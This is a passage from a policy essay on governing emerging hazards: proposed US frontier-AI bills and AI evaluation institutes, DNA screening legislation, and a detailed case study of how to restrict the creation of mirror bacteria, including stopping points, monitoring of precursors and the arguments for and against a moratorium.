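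Supporters can reply that a regulator with no interest in the industry's success may not care how much useful research it stops. People who develop instruments also need to work closely with the companies that will use them. Congress could therefore put instrument-building in Commerce and leave inspection and punishment to officials who don't answer to the same managers. This would be somewhat slower, since the builders could no longer put a new instrument into force on their own.

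There is a particularly strong case for separating no-fault reporting from licensing. The Commission's entity would encourage scientists to report problems without fear of blame, but it would also license laboratories, and a scientist might reasonably hesitate to report a mistake to the office that could withdraw the licence. Biosecurity could copy American aviation, where pilots send confidential safety reports to NASA, which removes the names before the aviation regulator sees them.

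### Capture and delegated power

Companies might gain too much influence over a new body, because its staff would need expertise found mostly in the industry. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* lists regulatory capture among the main challenges for DNA screening policy. The second FAS requirement addresses this by involving several sectors in risk assessment. FAS argues that closed groups of experts produce biased assessments because of their institutions' incentives. A wider group makes it harder for one sector to dominate, but large companies could still fill the meetings, so the body should pay the expenses of participants with no commercial interest. It should also publish who proposed each change to a rule.

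A development mandate also delegates a lot of power. FAS wants the institution to have legal authority to "rapidly build and adapt" new instruments. Congress can't know in advance what those instruments will be, so it would be letting officials impose duties that no legislator had voted on.

Vague authority can also fail in court. In the Commission's example, the agriculture department used its existing powers in 2020 to exempt some genetically engineered organisms from review, and a federal court struck down the rule in 2024. The Commission blames a mismatch between old laws and new technology, which is a good argument for a new law but also a reason to write it precisely.

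One compromise is to give the institution broad authority to design instruments and try them on volunteers, but much narrower authority to make them compulsory. Congress would list the types of requirement the institution could impose, such as screening, reporting or licensing, and any binding instrument would also have to go through public consultation.

### Giving existing agencies money and deadlines

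Congress could avoid most of these problems by giving new tasks to existing agencies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 3029* (2026), the narrow screening bill that the House passed in July, does this on a small scale by giving NIST work on standards. In the version introduced in April 2025, summarised by Congress.wiki, NIST would convene a consortium and report its findings within 18 months of the first meeting, whereas FAS expects its agency to have screening in operation in 18 months. The bill also took almost 15 months to pass the House, as BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2025) shows.

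S. 3741 is a more ambitious version of the same approach. It would give the Commerce Department and NIST most of a development mandate, but only for DNA synthesis. This is probably the best course while the case for a new agency is unproven. Congress would find out whether an existing department can build and maintain one instrument, and could extend the mandate to other hazards if the department did well.

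The weakness is that Congress has to notice each hazard separately and pass a law for it. Nobody would be responsible for looking for the next hazard, which is the job FAS most wants done. A small permanent team in NIST or the White House science office could do it, with a duty to publish its findings and enough money to build prototypes.

### AI institutes and their powers

In biology, agencies have legal powers over some hazards but employ few people who build new tools. For frontier AI, governments set up institutes to develop tools before they gave anyone much power over the models.

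Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. Its researchers test models for dangerous abilities, and in 2024 they released Inspect, free software that anyone can use to run such tests. The government gave the institute no legal power to demand access to models, so it depended on agreements with the companies that made them.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created the centre, so a later secretary could presumably close it. It also depends on Congress for money, as Gizmodo's *New bipartisan legislation takes a big step forward in restricting state regulation* reported in June 2026. That month an executive order established federal reviews of new frontier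 models, but Roll Call reported that they were voluntary.

An institute without legal powers can still give companies a skilled outside check for dangerous flaws and publish tools that other evaluators can use. But a company can stop cooperating just when the results start to look bad. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, complained to Senate leaders that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies allow. They asked for mandatory independent audits and government safety standards.

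Compulsory tests would not be enough either if the testing body had too few staff. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal under which CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model before release but could not block any. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. In a hypothetical year with 20 releases, if CAISI had the staff to evaluate only 12 in time, the other eight would reach the public without a completed evaluation. Companies would also have an incentive to release models when CAISI was busiest.

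### The frontier AI bills

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three proposals that would add legal force, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
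|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Outside evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, which apply before internal use as well as release |

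The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a full development mandate. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve or the inputs to their development, and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. CAISI now relies on cooperation, but the Act would give it the power to impose some of the pacing rules that AI companies and their critics have been debating.

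Such a broad power would face the objections about delegation, and CAISI would have to hire many evaluators quickly. Perhaps for that reason, most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the draft's biggest problem. During those 18 months, officials could stop a model but would lack most of the tools for deciding whether they should.

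The FRONTIER Act would rely on private expertise to create new instruments without a large public agency. Under the original July version, the government would license verification organisations to judge whether a company's own safety framework was adequate, and an outside auditor would check that the company followed it. The Foundation for American Innovation likes this arrangement because industry specialists have more capacity than the Commerce Department and can adjust their methods as models change.

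Verifiers could compete for business by being easy to satisfy. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a safeguard in the July text under which GAO would report every year on whether the auditors were still independent of the companies. That would reveal the problem, but Commerce would still have to revoke the licences of verifiers that had become too lenient, and it would need enough expertise of its own to recognise them.

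The July text also contained little about the office that would do this work. According to another LessWrong essay, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary in charge without a set procedure or a Senate vote. The text did not mention CAISI, which already employs people who evaluate models, so a new office might have had to recruit the same kind of specialists from scratch.

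While Congress considers these bills, a White House group called the SI Force has already given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licences would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. This kind of pressure is quick to apply, but it can disappear just as quickly when a president loses interest or a company resists.

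### A checklist of powers

A body's title is a poor guide to its mandate. A "coordination office" could have engineers and a budget for prototypes, while an "innovation agency" might only hold meetings. Legislators can use the table below to check what a bill would provide. The last column applies it to S. 3741. That bill's powers cover only DNA synthesis, except for the section 6 review and the sandbox, which cover biotechnology more widely.

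| Power | Coordination mandate | Development mandate | S. 3741 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find gaps and overlaps between agencies | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a single 90-day review |
| Bring agencies, companies and critics together | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assign existing work to a lead agency | Often | Yes, within its field | Partly, where existing law allows |
| Investigate hazards that no agency covers | Can ask others to | Yes, with its own staff | Partly, through the review and the sandbox |
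| Build or pay for new tools | No | Yes | Yes, through NIST |
| Test tools and protect volunteers from penalties | No | Yes | Tests, but no protection |
| Make a tool compulsory, including for private laboratories | No | Yes, or through a partner that must respond by a deadline | Yes, for suppliers |
| Audit and penalise | No | Yes, or through a separate enforcer | Yes, with fines through the courts |
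| Revise or retire a tool | Can recommend it | Yes, on a schedule | Yes, at least every two years |
| Spend a budget of its own | Small, for staff and meetings | Enough to build, test and maintain tools | No specific sum |

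## The whole procedure applied to one case: mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria don't exist, and no American agency is specifically responsible for preventing their creation. They are a good test of the whole procedure because a government would have to act without an accident record, a specimen or a species name.

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth mostly uses one form of each, with left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. On its own, it would function much like an ordinary bacterium, but other organisms' molecules would fit its molecules poorly. Evolution works in small steps and can't reverse every molecule at once, so a mirror bacterium could come only from a laboratory.

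### The warning of December 2024

In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects for the National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became a favourite. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) recounts how the enthusiasm turned to alarm. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells and attended the meeting, recalls that it included no immunologist or infectious-disease specialist. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, later took his worries to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman didn't, and neither did the experts he consulted. By early 2024 a larger group, including scientists who had wanted to build mirror bacteria, was trying to disprove the danger.

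That December, thirty-eight scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), which describes two dangers. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might fail to detect or fight a mirror infection. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might also be unable to attack mirror ones, which could then spread like an invasive species. The worst case the group couldn't rule out was fatal infection across a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

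They concluded that nobody should create a mirror organism without compelling evidence that it would be safe. They applied this even to organisms designed to die outside the laboratory, because such safeguards can fail and somebody could deliberately remove them.

The evidence is indirect. Experiments show that mirror proteins don't reliably provoke antibodies, but nobody has tested a whole mirror organism. The people raising the alarm are also closely connected. Coefficient Giving, a funder with a long-standing interest in catastrophic risks, paid for some of Esvelt's early work and supports the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, the non-profit behind many of the later meetings. These ties make an outside check valuable. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) reports that Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety independently examined the analysis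 and supported its key findings.

In 2024 the group thought mirror life was at least a decade away and would need large investments. The estimate has barely changed since. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND on 17 November, estimates that it is 10 to 30 years away. Cuéllar and colleagues warn that a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion, perhaps with help from AI, might shorten that time.

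### Answers to the six questions

*Can anyone name the dangerous items in advance?* A list of existing organisms can't do it. The select agent list names species that scientists already know to be dangerous, whereas the mirror version of a harmless laboratory bacterium might be a threat. DNA screening has a similar blind spot. A mirror gene can have the same sequence of letters as an ordinary one, so software that compares only letters would find nothing wrong. (The supplier would know, because mirror DNA is a different chemical product.)

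Officials could instead describe the hazard, for example as any self-replicating organism made from mirror-image molecules. HHS has already listed a combined coronavirus that nobody has documented. But the select agent rules apply to people who hold or transfer an agent, so they would cover a laboratory only after it had made a mirror bacterium, which is the step they need to prevent. A function-based rule that covers attempts to make one is the better choice.

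*Is the harm reversible?* The harm is almost certainly irreversible. Adamala and colleagues considered mirror antibiotics and resistant crops, but concluded that nobody could deploy them widely enough to stop the bacteria from spreading.

*How fast is the field changing?* Chemists are steadily making larger mirror molecules, but a living mirror cell is still far off. *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* (Zhu, 2025) reports that Zhu's laboratory in Hangzhou took nearly four years to make one large fragment of a mirror protein. The prohibition can stay the same for decades, but officials need to keep checking how far away the first mirror organism is.

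*How many actors could do the work?* No one can at present. Two people who co-wrote the warning said in Think Global Health in 2025 that they knew of no scientist with the long-term goal of creating mirror life. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) states that some laboratories have expressed that goal. These statements could both be true if those laboratories have since given up the goal, but a government needs to know whether they have. A pause by agreement is practical now, and a duty on suppliers will become more useful if the work gets cheaper.

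*Would the halted work supply the missing knowledge?* It would supply only a small part. Researchers can study how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules without making a mirror organism. Participants in a September 2025 workshop, reported in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), suggested testing agreed components in animals or in organoids, which are miniature tissues grown in a laboratory. Some uncertainty would remain because only a real mirror bacterium could show exactly how one behaves, but making one could itself cause the catastrophe. Halting work on mirror molecules, however, would stop much of the safety research.

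*Can an outsider observe compliance?* Outsiders can't observe it reliably. Kalra and colleagues find few dependable early warning signs. Purchases of unusual mirror-image ingredients might be one, but until somebody builds a system to track them, governments have to rely mainly on funding conditions and openness among scientists.

The answers favour a firm halt before anyone creates an organism, with money for safety studies that don't need one.

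### A cheap pause with a vague ending

A ban on creating mirror bacteria has almost no downside today because nobody can create them yet. If that becomes possible in 15 years, a five-year ban that starts now would end before it could delay any benefits, whereas one that starts then would delay them by five years and face opposition from people with careers and money at stake. Even then the loss would probably be small, because the clearest use for mirror bacteria would be to manufacture mirror molecules, which chemists can already make in other ways.

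For the same reason, a ban prevents no accidents today. For now, it discourages funders and researchers from working toward mirror bacteria and gives governments time to write laws.

The condition for lifting a moratorium is harder to set. At the National Academies workshop, the law professor Alta Charo recalled that the organisers of a 2015 summit on human gene editing advised a moratorium until there was a "societal consensus", which nobody defined. The proposed condition for mirror life, compelling evidence of safety, also leaves open who would judge the evidence. This vagueness matters little for mirror organisms, since halting work on them indefinitely would sacrifice few benefits, but it would matter much more if a government applied the same condition to research on mirror molecules.

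### The boundary with useful molecules

A single mirror molecule can't reproduce. *Mirror Life*, a March 2026 brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, rates the risks of such molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high. The molecules are also useful. The body breaks them down slowly and tends to react to them only mildly, so a dose of a mirror drug can last longer. According to Zhu, dozens are being developed as possible treatments for cancer, infections and other diseases. Mirror DNA could store data durably, and mirror enzymes might break down plastic.

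Most of the argument is about research that falls between making individual mirror molecules and building a mirror cell. Adamala and colleagues want no new limits on work with individual molecules, but they would prevent anyone from producing a complete mirror genome or a complete set of mirror proteins. Devaraj, Isaacs and colleagues, in *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, think this leaves too much unsettled, because it could be read as allowing everything up to the last step or as banning anything that could someday help to build a mirror cell. Two of the group's five members also signed the 2024 warning, so the criticism comes partly from people who share its aim.

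One argument is that a good stopping point should be easy to recognise and mark a difference that people care about. The line between gene editing that affects only one patient and editing that descendants would inherit has lasted 50 years. A line between "serious" and other diseases is much weaker because people disagree about which diseases are serious.

The group sets out five possible places to draw the line, without choosing one. The earliest would halt valuable research on ordinary cells. The last would allow a mirror bacterium that could survive only in a laboratory, and that is far too close to the danger. The strongest candidate is in between, at the creation of a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. A scientist would know whether one had been built.

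A mirror ribosome is also the most disputed place to draw the line. Katarzyna Adamala, the lead author of the warning, thinks getting from there to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward, according to Ornes. Zhu has been trying to make a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016 because it could greatly speed up drug discovery. He believes a huge gap would still separate it from a living cell. Andrew Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Ornes that mirror life was "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity, but at the workshop he suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line.

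An example with invented numbers shows why it is easier to agree on banning mirror bacteria than on banning a mirror ribosome. Suppose a catastrophe would do 10,000 units of harm, mirror bacteria would bring 1 unit of extra benefit, and a mirror ribosome would bring 50. Creating the bacteria is worthwhile only if it adds less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. For the ribosome, the limit is 1 in 200. A scientist who thinks the ribosome adds a 1 in 1,000 chance would allow it, and one who thinks it adds a 1 in 100 chance would not. They could still agree to ban the bacteria if both think creating them adds more than a 1 in 10,000 chance.

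### The case against restricting research now

Zhu makes the fullest argument that restrictions are premature. He accepts that banning the creation of anything that could endanger health or the environment "should be uncontroversial", but objects to halting basic research over such a distant possibility. Researchers can't yet assemble even an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. A mirror cell would need hundreds to thousands of components, many of which nobody has characterised.

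He and other critics also doubt that the danger is as clear as the warning suggests. Sugars called glycans already occur naturally in both left- and right-handed forms, so an immune system might react more strongly to a whole mirror bacterium than to an isolated mirror protein. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) quotes Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell, who points out that nobody knows whether such organisms could survive or compete outside controlled conditions.

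Another objection is that the restrictions single out handedness. If remote possibilities justify a moratorium, Zhu argues, they would justify one in many other parts of biology, chemistry and computing. A mirror molecule might be toxic or become a pollutant, but so might other unnatural molecules, and he would prefer guidelines for all of them. Sven Klussmann, a biochemist and founder of a drug company, accepts that the risks deserve attention but told Nature that "we should not restrict research too early", according to Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*.

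Zhu's alternative is adaptive governance with a checkpoint. Governments would reassess when somebody first assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. Because a mirror cell would be much harder to make, he expects that they would still have time to write rules, and would know more by then.

Supporters of early action agree that mirror life is far off, but they see this as the reason to act now. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, told Ornes that he was unworried at first because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind after looking at earlier steps in the immune response, when immune cells have to detect and seize an invader. Glycans may help with some of these steps, but nobody has shown that they would be enough. Because the harm would be so large and irreversible, doubt about the danger is a weak reason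 to go ahead.

Kalra and colleagues argue against adapting later because containment might become impossible with the first successful experiment, in which case a government that waited for evidence of harm would be too late. This is a strong argument against waiting for an accident, but it is weaker against Zhu's checkpoint, which comes well before a mirror organism. The checkpoint's main weakness is that it relies on governments acting quickly. The slow revision of the DNA screening guidance is a bad sign, and nobody knows how long it would take to get from an ordinary synthetic cell to a mirror one.

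Zhu's historical comparison is also weaker than it looks. He writes that a ban on molecular cloning long before the production of recombinant insulin would have been premature. Scientists paused some of that research in 1974 and still went on to produce recombinant insulin. But the pause was short and narrow, which supports his view that any limits on mirror molecules should be too.

Hardly anyone in the moratorium debate argues for building a mirror bacterium soon. The two sides disagree about the ribosome, and about whether to write binding rules before or after the checkpoint.

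### Who is bound so far

The meetings began in February 2025 at Asilomar, where the warning's supporters drew up a statement that mirror life should not be created unless research showed it would not pose severe risks. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined them in signing it. Conferences followed in Paris in June and Manchester in September. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes a separate workshop, co-hosted by Arizona State University and the University of Nevada, Reno, that concentrated on safety and governance and drew more than 125 participants.

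UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, has since recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. When its bioethics committee drafted the idea, however, Charo noted that there was no means of enforcing it. The UN advisory board has also called for clear red lines and a dedicated global forum.

The strongest measure is a US government policy issued in July 2026, which classes the creation of a mirror organism as dangerous gain-of-function research and bars federal funding for it. The ban covers research that "seeks" such a result, so an agency should refuse a grant with that aim even if success is decades away. But the policy doesn't define a mirror organism or mention precursors such as mirror ribosomes. A scientist could reasonably argue that a mirror ribosome project has no "non-trivial likelihood" of producing an organism and needs no special review.

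| Measure | What it covers | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar statement, 2025 | Creating mirror life | Nobody, though signatories have given their word |
| Refusals by the Sloan Foundation and other charities | Research leading to a mirror microbe | Scientists who want their money |
| Voluntary pledge by more than a dozen scientists, including Zhu | Dangerous molecules or organisms of either handedness | The scientists who made it |
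| UNESCO's recommended moratorium | Creating mirror cells | Nobody |
| UN advisory brief, 2026 | Red lines and a global forum | Nobody |
| US funding policy, July 2026 | Creating mirror organisms | Federal agencies, and the scientists and institutions they fund |

No government had passed a law against the research when Reardon covered the American policy, according to the translation on 虎嗅网. An American company with no federal funding or a laboratory in a country without restrictions could therefore still try to build a mirror bacterium.

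### What a development mandate would add

An institution with a mandate to develop regulatory instruments could design a way to track precursors and, if Congress gave it the authority, set rules that private laboratories must follow. Several parts of its programme already have supporters. The others are inferred from the results of earlier pauses, lists and trials.

| Part | Already proposed | Inferred from earlier cases |
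|---|---|---|
| Stopping points | Five candidate lines, including the mirror ribosome | A named body that must decide by a deadline whether work may cross a line, and publish its reasons |
| Monitoring of precursors | Tracking purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA and RNA | A trial with volunteer suppliers, and quick clearance for established drug developers |
| Review body | A global forum, and a group that represents the wider public | National authority over privately funded work, with immunologists and ecologists as members |
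| Revision | Regular review as science advances | A review every two years, and an extra one when somebody reaches an agreed milestone |

Devaraj and colleagues propose the stopping points and the public group, and Adamala and colleagues propose monitoring purchases. The institution could start by drawing a provisional line at the mirror ribosome. Work on individual mirror molecules would continue, but a laboratory close to completing a mirror ribosome would need approval before the last stage. This would burden very few laboratories, since Zhu's laboratory is still years from a simplified mirror ribosome.

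Monitoring could build on DNA screening. Suppliers would record whether each order was for ordinary or mirror material, and a reviewer would look at unusual mirror orders. The trial of split orders suggested for S. 3741's shared mechanism could also include mirror material, and drug companies could report how long the checks delayed them.

The 2019 meeting is a good argument for a broad review body, because enthusiastic specialists there overlooked a danger outside their own fields. Scientists who work on mirror molecules should advise the body but shouldn't make up a majority of its members.

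If nobody acts by a revision date, the ban on creating mirror organisms should continue, while any extra limits on individual molecules should lapse. The body could publish in advance the findings that would lead it to change the restrictions. For example, it might relax the controls on precursors if mirror components provoked strong immune responses in several unrelated species. It would need much stronger evidence before allowing anyone to create a mirror organism.

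None of this would stop a determined laboratory abroad. Kalra and colleagues therefore recommend that the United States commit never to develop mirror life, begin the slow work on legislation and treaties at the same time, and work with other scientific powers, especially China. The July policy complicates this cooperation because it bars federal funding for life-science research in countries of concern such as China. An American agency couldn't pay for safety tests in Zhu's laboratory, although few others have as much experience with mirror molecules. The two countries could instead each fund their own half of a joint study and publish the results together.
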